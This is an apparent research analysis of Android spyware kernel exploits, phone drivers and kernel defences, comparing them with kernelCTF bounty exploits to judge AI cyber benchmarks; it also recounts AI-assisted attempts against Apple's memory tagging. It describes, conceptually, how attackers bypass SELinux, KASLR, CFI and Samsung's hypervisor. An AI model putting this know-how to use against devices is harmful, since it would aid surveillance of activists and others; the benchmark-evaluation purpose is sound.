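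The kernel exploit accounted for nearly all of the break-in in this attack, taking the attacker from no access to root. The flaws are in upstream Linux, and Amnesty International estimates that they could affect more than a billion Android devices. Exploiting them still couldn't have earned a kernelCTF reward, because researchers can't plug anything into Google's virtual machine.

It's also unclear whether these were zero-days. Amnesty had found traces of the same exploit in another country in mid-2024, when no fix existed. Linux developers fixed the webcam and sound flaws in November 2024, a month before the attack in Belgrade. Android fixes only began arriving in February 2025, so the activist's phone was still open to flaws that anyone could already have found by reading Linux's public changes.

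The evidence about who was responsible is unusually strong. The phone was in police custody, the fake accessories all had the same implausible version number, and the attackers had copied a Cellebrite program onto the phone. Cellebrite replied that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products, though it was unclear whether its investigation had covered this case. Serbia's security agency didn't respond.

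After unlocking the phone, the authorities tried and apparently failed to install an app that Amnesty couldn't identify. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2024) reports at least two earlier cases in which the authorities used Cellebrite's exploits to install the spyware NoviSpy during police interviews. Cellebrite's users also exploited a Qualcomm kernel flaw, CVE-2024-43047, against a Serbian activist in December 2023, so its tools have relied on flaws in both vendor and upstream code.

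### One image and no known kernel exploit

The attack on Samsung's image-reading code gave access to every photo and video on a phone through a single flaw, CVE-2025-21042. Google Project Zero (2025) analysed six image files that people had uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, between July 2024 and February 2025. The files' format can carry instructions for processing the picture, such as correcting for the camera's lens. Samsung's code didn't check that an instruction stayed within the picture. The attackers put thousands of instructions into a tiny image and used them to alter the memory around it until the phone ran their command.

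WhatsApp doesn't normally download images from unknown senders automatically, so the victim probably had to tap the picture. A Samsung service that scans new images then triggered the bug. Google Project Zero considers the bug shallow enough that someone could have found it by reading the code or by feeding the library random files.

It's less certain that the whole operation worked without a kernel exploit. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the spyware in the files and named it LANDFALL. It was designed to record through the microphone, track the phone's location, and collect contacts and call logs, which takes access to much more than photos. It also included a component for changing SELinux's rules, which normally requires far more privileges than an image-scanning service has. The attackers may therefore have had another exploit, possibly for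 the kernel, that nobody has recovered.

Unit 42 couldn't attribute the attack to a known group. The uploads suggest targets in Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco, and the servers resemble those of Stealth Falcon, a group active in the Middle East. The spyware's first component is called "Bridge Head", a name that several surveillance vendors use, including NSO and Variston.

### Cases from 2026

No public analysis of a 2026 Android attack seems to be as detailed as those of the earlier chains. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) describes a flaw in the Android Framework, the layer between apps and the operating system, that attackers were using against selected targets in June. The flaw lets an attacker already on the phone gain privileges without exploiting the kernel. Nobody has publicly named the attackers.

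The best-documented new spyware chain, DarkSword, targets iPhones and exploits six flaws (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). Several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups have used it in separate campaigns since November 2025. If Android chains circulate in the same way, many attackers could use the same kernel exploit, and few of them would need the skill to write it.

In a research demonstration, Google Project Zero (2026) built a complete Android exploit chain that took over a Pixel 9 without any action by its owner, partly to answer doubts about whether anyone but the best-resourced attackers could do this. The team exploited a flaw in a media decoder and then one in a driver that the decoder's sandbox could reach. This suggests that a chain can be short if the attacker picks an entry point with access to a weak driver.

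### How much of the work is in the kernel

The table compares the seven attacks with enough public detail. Its last column shows how many of the known flaws in each attack were used in the kernel stage, including address leaks.

| Attack | Access before the kernel stage | Kernel code at fault | Was a fix public? | Flaws for the kernel stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung app, 2020 | System user | Samsung display driver | No | 2 of 3 |
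| Chrome, November 2022 | Past Chrome's sandbox | Arm graphics driver | Yes, when Google found the attack | 1 of 3 |
| Samsung browser, December 2022 | Past the browser's sandbox, then system user | Arm graphics driver, then upstream sound code | Yes for the driver, partly for the sound code | 2 to 4 of 6 |
| Chrome on Mali phones | Chrome's graphics process | Upstream timers | Not on Android | 1 of 3 |
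| Chrome on Qualcomm phones | Chrome's graphics process | Qualcomm graphics driver | Unclear | 1 of 3 |
| Cellebrite, December 2024 | A locked phone in hand | Upstream USB drivers | In Linux, but not on Android | 3 of 3 |
| Samsung images, 2024–2025 | Image-scanning service | None found | – | 0 of 1 |

In the four browser attacks, between a third and two-thirds of the flaws belonged to the kernel stage. The two-thirds figure comes from the December 2022 attack and holds only if the kernel stage includes the Mali flaw that gave the attackers system privileges. That flaw was in kernel code, but the attackers used it to take over a privileged service and needed the sound flaw to complete the attack.

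The number of flaws is only a rough guide to the amount of work. A flaw that others have already found and explained may take days to exploit, while a new one may take months. Attackers can also reuse methods from earlier exploits, and they have to build the spyware and the servers that deliver it. None of these investigations established how long any stage took. A reasonable guess is that the kernel stage takes about a third of the exploit-writing effort in a browser chain, but a tenth or two-thirds would also fit the evidence.

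An exploit chain fails if any exploit in it is missing, so even a small share of the work can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose, hypothetically, that a spyware company has a 90% chance of developing each of the two exploits that come before the kernel and a 30% chance of developing the kernel exploit. If the chances are independent, it completes the chain 90% × 90% × 30% = 24% of the time. An AI system that raises the chance of developing the kernel exploit to 90% raises the chance of completing the chain to 73%. For a beginner with a 5% chance at each of the first two exploits, the same increase from 30% to 90% raises the chance of completing the chain from less than 0.1% to about 0.2%.

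Help with kernel exploits alone is therefore most useful to attackers who can already carry out the rest of the attack, or who need little else because of how they access the phone, such as police who physically have it. A beginner would gain far more from an AI system that could also write the browser exploits.

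## Phone drivers and graphics chips as attackers' way into the kernel

Attackers exploited a vendor driver in four of the six Android spyware attacks with a known kernel exploit. A vendor driver is kernel code that a chip or phone maker adds to run one component. kernelCTF's virtual machines contain no phone drivers. How much this omission matters depends on how often attackers use drivers and on whether exploiting one takes different skills.

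### What an app can reach

A program uses a driver by opening a special file that represents the component. Android checks each attempt to open one against Linux's ordinary file permissions and SELinux's rules, which are especially strict for apps that users install. These checks prevent apps from using most drivers.

The graphics driver is the main exception, because apps need the graphics processor (GPU) to draw on the screen. Google explains that sending every request through a separate process would slow the phone down, so the software that prepares the requests runs inside each app and talks to the kernel driver directly. A malicious app can bypass that software and send requests that the driver's developers never expected.

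In *The Doom of Device Drivers*, Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues looked for non-graphics drivers that apps can reach. They extracted the permissions and SELinux rules from the system software of 131 recent Android devices by seven manufacturers, and checked the results with a test app. They found 11 such drivers, including ones for signal processors, image decoders and AI chips.

The drivers that an ordinary app can open vary a lot between phones. Jenkins found that an app on a Pixel 7 could open few drivers besides the graphics driver. Two phones with MediaTek chips exposed several more. Apps often can't list the available drivers, but they can open one if they know its name, so an attacker has to work out what each model exposes. Other processes have different permissions. For example, the process that decodes audio and video can use some drivers that apps can't.

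Attackers can also reuse graphics driver exploits across many phones. Android phones run many kernel versions with different manufacturers' changes, so an attacker who targets other kernel code may need many exploits. In 2021, most of these phones had either a Qualcomm Adreno or an Arm Mali GPU. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) points out that two graphics exploits could therefore cover most of them.

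Two GPU exploits may no longer be enough to cover Android phones. Maar and colleagues count four GPU suppliers: Qualcomm, Arm, Samsung and Imagination Technologies, whose PowerVR GPUs are in many cheaper phones. InfoconDB's description of the conference talk *Android Universal Root* suggests that PowerVR may have the largest share of Android devices. That is hard to reconcile with Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025), which puts the share of Arm's Mali GPUs at about 45%, because if both were right, Qualcomm and Samsung together would have less than 10%.

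Driver code also tends to get less outside scrutiny than upstream code, although this varies by driver. According to the talk's description, Google had received only one vulnerability report about PowerVR, but many about Mali and Adreno. Mali now gets much more attention. Google and Arm reviewed its driver together, using automated tests and manual inspection, and found two memory flaws, both in changes made by Google's Pixel team.

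### How often attackers exploit drivers

Google has published three useful counts, each with a different definition:

| Period | What Google counted | In drivers | In the upstream kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | All Android zero-days that someone detected and disclosed | 5, all in graphics drivers | 2 |
| 2023 | Android zero-days that gave local privilege escalation | 4, all in graphics drivers | 1 |
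| 2023 to early 2026 | Android driver flaws that GTIG detected in real attacks and reported | 16 | Not counted |

The 2021 figures come from Stone, who attributes three of the five driver flaws to Adreno and two to Mali. The 2023 figures come from *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024), which lists nine Android zero-days, only five of which gave local privilege escalation. Elsewhere, the review gives the number of graphics-driver zero-days as five instead of four. The fifth may be one of the two information leaks it lists separately.

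Maar and colleagues describe the 2023 figure as four of five full exploit chains, but Stone and colleagues counted flaws, and attackers may have used more than one of those flaws in the same chain.

The third count is from Project Zero, which calls drivers a "soft target" on Android. It covers drivers of all kinds, and there is no matching count for the rest of the kernel, so it doesn't show what share of kernel exploits targeted drivers. But it does show that attackers kept exploiting drivers after 2023.

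In the first two counts combined, nine of 12 flaws (75%) were in graphics drivers. Even if these 12 were a random sample of the kernel flaws attackers exploit, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. The sample is not random, because it includes only flaws that someone caught. It also mostly reflects the work of surveillance vendors, to whom Stone and colleagues attributed 13 of the 17 zero-days in Google products and Android devices in 2023.

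Attackers have also used other vendor drivers. Zero Day Engineering lists five exploited flaws in Qualcomm and Arm drivers, two of them in the driver for Qualcomm's signal processor. Maar and colleagues found that an app can reach that type of driver on some phones.

In March 2026, Google disclosed CVE-2026-21385 and warned of limited, targeted exploitation. According to CyberScoop, the flaw is in a Qualcomm display component and affects 234 chipsets. CyberInsider traces the fix to code in Qualcomm's graphics driver that calculates how to align blocks of memory. Attackers like these drivers because a single mistake can affect hundreds of chip models.

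Reports of "graphics driver" flaws don't always concern the kernel. Sekoia's *Poisoned Source* (November 2026) describes how APT29, a group tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service, attacked visitors to compromised and fake websites. *Hackers used Chrome and Snapdragon GPU flaws to hack Android phones* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the attackers combined a Chrome flaw with CVE-2025-27038, "a bug in Qualcomm's Adreno GPU driver". But Charrier and colleagues place that bug in the graphics library, outside the kernel, and say that exploiting it gives control of Chrome's graphics process.

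The attackers stole browser cookies and saved logins, which may not have required a kernel exploit. They also took the phone's file of saved Wi-Fi passwords, which ordinary apps can't read, so they may have gained further privileges in a way the press report doesn't describe.

### Upstream flaws in Android attacks

Attackers also use upstream flaws on phones. The two non-driver zero-days of 2021, the timer flaw CVE-2025-38352 and the USB flaws that Cellebrite's customers exploited were all in the upstream kernel. Stone notes that upstream developers knew about both 2021 flaws before attackers used them on Android. The developers had discussed one on a public mailing list in 2016 and written a patch, but nobody submitted it. The attackers may have found the 2021 flaws by reading old discussions and fixes, much as some kernelCTF researchers do.

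Upstream kernel flaws could become more attractive to attackers. Phones with Linux 5.10 or later must ship with a kernel that Google builds, and manufacturers add their drivers as separate modules. An upstream exploit should therefore need fewer changes to work across brands than it did in 2021, which weakens one reason for preferring graphics drivers.

Google is also making the Mali driver harder to attack. With Arm's help, it sorted the driver's commands into those that ordinary apps need, those for measuring performance, and those that are obsolete or only for driver development. Phones that adopt the resulting filter block the last group and reserve the performance commands for developers. The general version of the filter arrived in an update of Android 16, according to the Android Open Source Project's *GPU syscall filtering*. Attackers can still reach flaws in the commands that ordinary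 apps need.

For spyware attacks on Android, the claim that bounty exploits are a good sample of real attacks is still mostly false. If 75% of the attackers' kernel targets are graphics drivers, a benchmark built from kernelCTF covers at most the other 25%. An AI system that succeeded on every upstream target could have an overall success rate anywhere from 25% to 100%, depending on how well it attacked the drivers. The true share of drivers is uncertain, but it would have to be far lower than the records suggest for bounty exploits to be representative. Some upstream bounty exploits also attack code that an Android app can't reach.

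### How driver flaws differ from bounty flaws

Many driver flaws come from mistakes in sharing memory. The phone divides its physical memory into small blocks called pages. Each program uses its own set of addresses rather than physical ones, and the kernel keeps a table for each program that matches these addresses to physical pages and records whether the program may write to each page. Adding an entry to this table is called mapping a page.

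The GPU has its own page tables, and the graphics driver has to keep them consistent with the program's. When an app draws a picture, the app and the GPU may both use the pages that hold it. The driver has to map each page with the right permissions and remove every mapping before the kernel can safely reuse the page. Other drivers also map a chip's control registers, the addresses through which software gives the chip instructions.

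If a driver maps the wrong page, gives the wrong permission or leaves an old mapping in place, a program can access memory that belongs to the kernel or to other programs. The Record describes a Mali flaw from 2021 that let an ordinary user write to read-only pages. Beer (2022) describes a later flaw with the same effect, which attackers used against the Pixel 6. Read-only pages can hold files and code that more privileged programs rely on, so changing them can be enough to take over a phone.

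GCVE's *CVE-2026-22167* (2026) records a flaw that lets an ordinary program make the GPU write to arbitrary physical pages, including pages the kernel is using. GCVE's record showed no known exploitation as of May 1, 2026.

A typical bounty exploit takes more steps to gain the same kind of power. The researcher has to control what replaces or sits next to a damaged object in the kernel heap, the memory that holds the kernel's small objects, and then expand a limited initial ability to read or write memory. An attacker with a good mapping flaw can skip most of this work because the flaw already gives access to whole pages of memory. Google's experimental kernelCTF mitigations protect the heap, so they would do little against such an attacker.

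The two kinds of flaw overlap because the graphics driver keeps its own records in the kernel heap, and a mistake in freeing one can cause an ordinary use-after-free. GitHub's *Pwning the all Google phone with a non-Google bug* explains how a researcher exploited such a flaw, CVE-2022-38181, in the Mali driver. The driver kept a list of graphics memory that the kernel could reclaim when memory ran short. An app could add memory to this list while the driver was still using that memory. When the kernel reclaimed the memory, it also freed the driver's record of it, but the driver kept the record's address.

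The researcher then replaced the freed record, much as a kernelCTF researcher would. But the replacement record described GPU memory, so the researcher gained control over physical pages and then root from an ordinary app. Attackers used the same flaw. Google (2023) cites it as an example of a known flaw that worked like a zero-day because phones lacked the fix.

Zero Day Engineering lists five exploited driver flaws. Four are in code that manages memory, and two of those four are use-after-free bugs. The list is too short to give reliable proportions, but it suggests that the categories "memory management" and "use-after-free" can overlap, and that a benchmark designer who sorted flaws only by bug type could miss what makes driver flaws different.

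Much less is known about attackers' methods than about the flaws they exploit. Of the 58 zero-days across all platforms that Stone reviewed for 2021, only five had a publicly available exploit. For example, Hawkes identified an exploited Adreno flaw from that year as a use-after-free without having seen the attackers' code. The attackers might have used familiar heap techniques or some feature of the GPU to exploit it.

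### A simple flaw in the Pixel 10

In May 2026, Project Zero described a driver flaw that could be exploited with almost no heap manipulation. The driver for the Pixel 10's video-decoding chip let a program map the chip's control registers but didn't check how much memory the program requested. A program that requested too much could access physical memory beyond the registers, including the memory that holds the kernel, and read or change the kernel's code and data.

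KASLR didn't help, because it randomizes only the kernel's virtual address, and the kernel's physical address on a Pixel is always the same. The attacker therefore didn't need to leak an address or search for the kernel. Two researchers found the flaw in two hours, and writing the full exploit took less than a day.

The Pixel driver also gave programs unusually direct access to the hardware. Upstream Linux has a driver for an older chip by the same maker, but it works through Linux's standard interface for video devices. Project Zero had earlier reported a flaw with the same effect in another driver by the Pixel driver's developers, and had hoped they would check their other code.

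An ordinary app couldn't use the video driver directly, so the attacker first had to take over the process that decodes media, as in Project Zero's Pixel 9 chain. That step was harder than the kernel exploit. Google fixed the driver in February 2026, 71 days after the bug was reported.

This flaw may be exceptionally easy to exploit, even compared with other driver flaws. Project Zero called it the "holy grail" of kernel vulnerabilities. But attackers can choose which of a phone's drivers to target, so whether they can find one easy flaw matters more to them than how hard the average driver flaw is to exploit.

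### How much of the skill carries over

Jenkins also did bounty-style work on a phone driver, examining two flaws in MediaTek's driver for decoding JPEG images. The first let a program read and write outside a table in kernel memory. Jenkins gained only a limited ability to write zeros from this flaw and, despite considerable effort, found no way to build a full exploit, so driver flaws are not always easy to exploit, even for an expert.

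The second flaw was a race between two requests. If one started a decoding job while the other was cleaning up, the driver could subtract from the same reference count once too often. The kernel then freed the object for an open file while a program was still using it. The flaw is very similar to the Debian terminal bug that Jann Horn exploited, although it was in a phone's image decoder and the Debian bug was in long-established upstream code.

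Jenkins knew of several techniques for exploiting a freed file object, including the cross-cache attack, but looked for a new one that would still work if Linux adopted SLAB_VIRTUAL, one of the defences that Google tested in kernelCTF. A researcher who had learned to get past that defence in kernelCTF could have used that knowledge here.

Horn's work is further evidence that people can transfer these skills. According to Beer, Horn started auditing the Mali driver after the attack on the Pixel 6. Horn later helped find the Pixel 10 flaw. But Horn is an unusually experienced researcher, so this doesn't show how well a typical bounty winner would do.

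Attackers may also rely mostly on familiar techniques. Stone found that all but two of the 58 zero-days from 2021 resembled earlier public research, and neither exception was an Android flaw. Several researchers had built Android exploit chains that went through the graphics driver before the attacks were discovered. Stone raises the possibility that investigators mainly detect what they know how to recognise, in which case the most original attacks would be missing from the records.

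Some driver exploits require knowledge that kernelCTF doesn't test. In their review, Google and Arm also found a flaw in the Mali GPU's firmware, the software that runs on the graphics chip. They confirmed that an attacker could use it to gain limited control of the firmware and from there attack the kernel. The attack required a detailed understanding of how the chip carries out instructions. An expert in exploiting Linux servers would have to learn this first, which would probably be harder for a chip without public documentation.

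The skill claim is therefore more plausible than the sample claim. Someone who can exploit difficult use-after-free bugs in kernelCTF can probably exploit many similar bugs in drivers, and would have little trouble with a flaw like the one in the Pixel 10. Bounty results provide little evidence about two other tasks, finding a reachable driver and learning how its hardware works.

The reverse inference is weaker, because an attacker who can exploit a simple mapping flaw may be unable to win a kernelCTF reward. Low bounty scores are therefore weak evidence of safety here. An AI system could fail every difficult heap task in a benchmark and still help someone take over a phone through a badly written driver.

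Tests on vendor drivers could show how large this problem is. Shehada and Qian's Android tests used upstream flaws, so they don't measure it. Google ran its automated tests of the Mali driver partly in the cloud, without a phone or graphics chip, which suggests a benchmark could include at least some driver tasks on ordinary servers. Tasks that require the GPU itself to write to memory would probably still need the real chip or a good simulation.

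## Kernel defences on phones that bounty targets lack

Phones have several kernel defences that Google's test servers don't. Some limit which kernel code an app can reach, and others limit what an attacker can do after corrupting kernel memory. These defences seem to make phones harder to exploit, although phone makers leave some of them off and many driver flaws let attackers bypass others.

### Keeping apps away from the kernel

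Besides SELinux's rules and ordinary file permissions, every app a user installs on Android runs under seccomp, a filter that blocks some of the requests a program can make to the kernel.

*OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) lists what an app can still reach on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones. Much of it is core Linux code, such as the code for memory, files, timers, basic networking and locks. GhostLock, the kernelCTF flaw that also worked from an Android app, is in the locking code. The app can also reach Android's system for passing messages between programs, the graphics driver and, on some models, drivers for other chips. For example, Jheng, Ramdhan and Pan found in *Dancing with Exynos Coprocessor* (2025) that Samsung's SELinux rules let apps open the driver for the company's AI chip.

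SELinux on phones restricts even root, whereas a kernelCTF researcher who becomes root outside the sandbox can read the flag. But bypassing SELinux often takes little extra work. Once Google Project Zero (2026) could write to kernel memory on a Pixel 9, it needed to change only one setting to stop SELinux from enforcing its rules. 8kSec's *Android SELinux Internals Part III* describes a stealthier method that exempts only the attacker's program from the rules. Samsung and Huawei block that method, but it works on Xiaomi phones and most others. On most phones, then, SELinux hinders attackers mainly before they have exploited the kernel.

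### Checks on corrupted memory

The kernel stores the addresses of many functions it will run later. An attacker who overwrites one of these addresses can make the kernel run other code. Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks that the address belongs to a function of the expected type. It doesn't protect other data, and it still lets an attacker swap one function for another of the same type.

Google Project Zero used such a swap on the Pixel 9. The exploit replaced the functions for one kind of file with those for another, so the kernel misinterpreted the file's data and let the attacker choose which memory to read or write. The researcher had learned the method by studying an exploit from a real attack a couple of years earlier, probably the December 2022 attack through Samsung's browser.

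Pointer authentication, a feature of newer Arm processors, adds a cryptographic signature to an address. The processor checks the signature before using the address, so an attacker can't simply replace the address with another. Attackers can still change ordinary data and any addresses that developers left unsigned. When Project Zero adapted its media-decoder exploit to the Pixel 10, which signs return addresses in the decoder, the team had to find a different function to overwrite, which took only some trial and error.

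Memory tagging counters use-after-free bugs and buffer overflows more directly. The processor gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 tags and stores the matching tag in any address that points to it. When the kernel frees an object, it changes the tag, so a program that uses the old address usually triggers an error. If the new tag is random, the old address still matches 1 time in 16. An exploit that needs two independent matches succeeds 1 time in 256, and each failure may cause a crash that alerts the phone's owner.

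Memory tagging (MTE) is weaker against flaws in how a driver maps pages. GitHub's *Bypassing MTE with CVE-2025-0072* describes a flaw in Arm's Mali graphics driver that lets an attacker run code in the kernel even with tagging on.

### Samsung's guard outside the kernel

A hypervisor is software that has more control over the processor than the kernel does. Cloud companies use hypervisors to run virtual machines, but Samsung also uses one to guard the kernel on its phones. Pazukhin (2026), in *From graphics driver to root shell*, describes four layers of protection:

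- Real-time Kernel Protection stops the kernel from changing page tables without the hypervisor's approval. An attacker therefore can't simply map kernel memory into an ordinary program.
- Kernel Data Protection guards SELinux's settings and the records of which user each program runs as.
- DEFEX keeps a list of programs that may perform sensitive operations, so a malicious app that becomes root still can't do everything root normally can.
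- JOPP and ROPP scramble function and return addresses with secret values. If an attacker writes in an ordinary address, the phone unscrambles it into nonsense and crashes.

These layers would stop many bounty exploits at the last step, when the attacker changes the kernel's record of which user is running the program, although that step worked on the Pixel 9.

All four layers monitor the main processor, but the graphics chip can write to memory without going through it. Pazukhin used a flaw in Qualcomm's graphics driver to make the chip change a page table. The exploit then switched off SELinux and added code to a process that was already running as root.

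According to Pazukhin, the exploit switched off SELinux by changing its settings through the main processor. This is puzzling because the hypervisor supposedly makes those settings read-only no matter how the main processor reaches them. The settings may not have had that protection on the phone in question.

Pazukhin believes this gap is why many exploits in real attacks target a particular graphics chip instead of code that all Android phones share. If so, Samsung's defences have made attackers' exploits less like those in kernelCTF, which has no graphics drivers.

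### Where Google's servers are better protected

KASLR is more of an obstacle on kernelCTF's current target than on a Pixel. Pixels keep the kernel at a fixed physical address and never move the linear map, a second set of addresses that Linux gives most physical memory. An attacker can therefore calculate a working address for the kernel's data without leaking one. Google Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) notes that many other phones, including the Galaxy S25, randomise the kernel's physical location. According to Project Zero, the problem has been known since 2016, but Android and Linux developers gave it low priority.

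The kernel heap on a phone may also have weaker protection than the heap on kernelCTF's retired mitigation target. Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues (2024) found in *Defects-in-Depth* that phone makers often ship kernels that leave out effective defences included in Android's main kernel.

Attackers face some of the same heap problems on phones and bounty targets. Maar's *From KernelSnitch to Practical msg_msg/pipe_buffer Heap KASLR Leaks* evaluated one technique for locating heap objects on three of kernelCTF's LTS kernels and on a Pixel 8a.

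| Defence | On phones by default | On kernelCTF targets |
|---|---|---|
| SELinux | All Android phones | Root can read the flag without defeating it |
| System-call filter | For apps on all Android phones | A sandbox, but not Android's filter |
| Control-flow integrity | Pixel 9; Samsung has its own version | Probably not |
| Pointer authentication | Recent Apple devices and, at least in the media decoder, the Pixel 10 | No, it needs an Arm processor |
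| Memory tagging | iPhone 17; off on Pixels unless the owner chooses Advanced Protection | No, it needs an Arm processor |
| Hypervisor guarding the kernel | Samsung and Huawei | Nothing comparable |
| KASLR | Yes, but ineffective on Pixels | Yes, and exploits must now defeat it |
| Experimental heap defences | Generally not | Only on the retired mitigation target |

### What the Pixel 9's missing defences were worth

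Project Zero's Pixel 9 exploit chain provides rare estimates of how long each defence delays an attacker. The kernel flaw was in BigWave, a video-decoding driver. If a decoding job took too long, the driver could stop waiting for it and let the program close its connection, which freed the job's memory while a background thread could still be using it.

The rest of the exploit began much like a kernelCTF exploit. The researcher sent ordinary messages between programs until their contents replaced the freed object, which let the researcher control where the driver wrote 2,144 bytes. Because KASLR was ineffective, the researcher already knew a useful address to target.

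The same code review found three flaws within a couple of hours. Someone had reported one of them in February 2024, and Google hadn't fixed it 16 months later, although the fix only required swapping two lines.

The table gives Project Zero's estimates for both stages of the chain. The decoder ran without a seccomp filter on the Pixel 9, even though Android's standard code includes one and several other phones used it.

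| Work | Media decoder | Kernel driver |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and tools | About 3 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Finding the flaw | Under 2 days | Under 1 day |
| Writing the exploit | 8 person-weeks | 3 weeks for a basic version |
| Extra time if the missing defence had worked | At least 1 person-month (seccomp) | About 6 weeks (KASLR) |

The kernel exploit took 3 of the 11 weeks of exploit writing, or 27%. If KASLR and the filter had both worked, it would have taken 9 of about 21 weeks, or 43%. Both figures are close to the rough guess of a third for browser chains, though this chain started with an audio message instead of a web page.

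A working KASLR would have tripled the time needed for the kernel exploit, and the Project Zero team says it might then have given up on this flaw. A spyware company with paying customers might well have continued. The preparation also matters less to a company that attacks many phones, because it can reuse the tools. But Project Zero's researchers are among the best in the field, and a less experienced team could take much longer at every stage.

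Memory tagging might have helped too. Project Zero thinks Apple's version would make a similar flaw in an iPhone's kernel harder, though not impossible, to exploit. The Pixel 9's hardware supports tagging, but Google leaves it off for most users.

### Harder for some flaws than for others

Maar's comparison of Android flaws helps explain why the same defences can be hard to overcome in one attack but irrelevant in another. An attacker with an upstream heap flaw usually has to get past heap hardening, find kernel addresses and cope with differences between phones. A flaw of this kind from kernelCTF will probably be harder to exploit on a phone.

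A driver flaw that leaves the attacker with access to a freed physical page avoids heap hardening. It also avoids CFI, because the attacker changes only data, and KASLR usually doesn't matter because the attacker already has a way to reach the page.

Maar found such flaws in drivers written by phone makers and used them to get from an ordinary app to root. The exploits worked on the Galaxy S26 and S26 Ultra, Xiaomi 17, Oppo Find X9 Ultra and OnePlus Ace 6 Ultra, all running the makers' own July 2026 software. Where SELinux blocked apps from reaching a driver, Maar first used a logic flaw in the maker's software to take over a more privileged process. The project took a few weeks, according to *OEMpocalypse Now*, a summary by Calif, the security firm where Maar works. Maar thinks a focused review of the drivers would probably have caught all the kernel flaws.

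Phones are probably harder targets than kernelCTF's servers for an attacker who has to use a particular upstream flaw, but they can be easier for one who can look for a badly written driver. Adding phone-like defences to a server benchmark would make it a better test of the first kind of attack but do little to improve it as a test of the second. ExploitGym, for example, can measure how much KASLR hinders an AI system, but it can't test Arm's memory tagging because its kernel tasks use PC-type processors.

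### AI against Apple's memory tagging

The best-documented attempts to use AI against memory tagging are on Apple computers. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) combines tagging with other protections. TechRadar's *This work is a glimpse of what is coming* dates MIE's release to September 2025, with the iPhone 17. Apple also built MIE into the M5 chip for Macs. In May 2026, Calif announced the first public exploit to corrupt kernel memory on an M5 Mac with MIE on. The exploit starts from an ordinary user account and gains root access.

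Claude Mythos Preview, a model few companies could use at the time, helped Calif's team throughout. Bruce Dang found the flaws on April 25, Dion Blazakis joined the firm two days later, and Josh Maine built the tools. They had a working exploit by May 1. Calif says the model found the flaws quickly because they were of known types, but credits human expertise with the harder job of getting past a new defence.

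The exploit used two flaws that Apple fixed in macOS 26.6. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) described them after the fix. Both arise when a Mac connects to a malicious file server. The first makes the kernel treat an object as the wrong type, and the second reveals leftover data from kernel memory. ironPeak links the exploit to a different flaw, which Apple fixed in macOS 26.5, but the team's own account is more reliable.

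The exploit is good evidence of what experts and an AI system can do together in a week, but it's hard to judge how much the AI contributed. Calif promised a full technical report after presenting the exploit at a conference on August 5, but its list of Apple write-ups, with entries up to September 30, doesn't include the report. Nobody has shown how long the same experts would have taken without AI.

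Blazakis and colleagues also invited others to build their own exploit from the two flaws. Suiche (2026), in *Calif MIE, Part I*, gave the job to an AI agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download. In 43 hours of active work over five days, the agent gained a primitive that could write four bytes at a time and a way to read small pieces of kernel memory. It also worked out the kernel's random location on nine separate boots, but it didn't get root.

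Apple's other defences blocked two obvious routes. The agent could not change the records of which user each program runs as, because they were in protected memory, and pointer authentication prevented it from forging the most useful addresses. The agent also needed to find useful leftover data in the leaked memory, but this rarely appeared on a nearly idle virtual machine. It spent two days on this problem.

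Suiche left the technical choices to the agent but reviewed its progress, told it when it had reached a dead end, and told it to look at the crash logs. This was less help than Calif's experts gave. The agent also wrote the published account, so its judgement that the rest of the job required no new insight deserves some scepticism.

The attempt may also show little about memory tagging. Most of the work took place on a virtual machine, and the account lists KASLR and pointer authentication as active defences, but not tagging. Calif's exploit ran directly on an M5 Mac with MIE on. The two attempts differed in the AI model, the people and the machine, so it is unclear which of these explains Kimi K3's failure to get root.

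## Reliability, stealth and portability

An exploit that gets root once, on a machine its author controls, may be useless to a spyware company. The company needs reliability, because a failed attempt can crash the target's phone. It also needs stealth, so that neither the owner nor an investigator finds traces of the attack, and portability, because its customers' targets use many phone models and software versions.

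An exploit can be reliable without being portable or stealthy. STAR Labs reports that Lee's exploit for the traffic-control flaw CVE-2026-53264 got root on a laptop in all ten runs, taking between 9 and 111 seconds. But it relied on addresses that differ between kernels, so it wasn't portable. It also wasn't built for stealth. It couldn't return the hijacked kernel thread to normal work, so it put the thread to sleep for about nine minutes.

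Professionals treat these demands as extra work. *Exploit Engineering*, a talk by Halbronn, Plaskett and Adams, exploit developers at the security company NCC Group, covers "Reliability and Scalability" as well as exploitation techniques. It also discusses the challenges of going beyond a proof of concept, which only shows that an attack is possible.

### The price of a failed try

A contestant whose exploit crashes a test machine can usually restart it and try again. If a spyware operator's exploit crashes a phone, the owner may become suspicious and ask someone to examine it. The phone may also have recorded what the kernel was doing when it crashed. An investigator who works out the flaw from that record can report it, and the spyware company can then no longer use the exploit against any target who installs the fix.

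Suppose an exploit succeeds 20% of the time and each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

This exploit has a one in five chance of working on a single try, which may be all an operator gets. It would still usually pass a test that requires only one success in ten tries.

The risk also grows with each target. Suppose an operator attacks 100 people once each, and every failure has a 2% chance of exposing the flaw. With the exploit that works 20% of the time, the operator should expect 80 failures and about an 80% chance of exposing the flaw. With one that works 95% of the time, the operator should expect five failures and about a 10% chance.

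Some failed attempts do no damage, and the exploit can try again at once. If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* is the chance that it crashes the phone, an exploit that keeps trying until one of these happens will succeed with probability *s* / (*s* + *c*). With a 20% chance of success per attempt, it will succeed 20% of the time if the chance of a crash is 80%, but 20/21 of the time, or about 95%, if the chance of a crash is 1%. A spy can therefore accept a low success rate per attempt if the failures are harmless.

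Public tests demand much less than a spyware operator does:

| Test | Reliability needed | Stealth needed | Portability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| kernelCTF's LTS target, early rules | None for the base reward; 90% for a bonus | None | One kernel version |
| kernelCTF's retired mitigation target | 70% | None | One kernel version |
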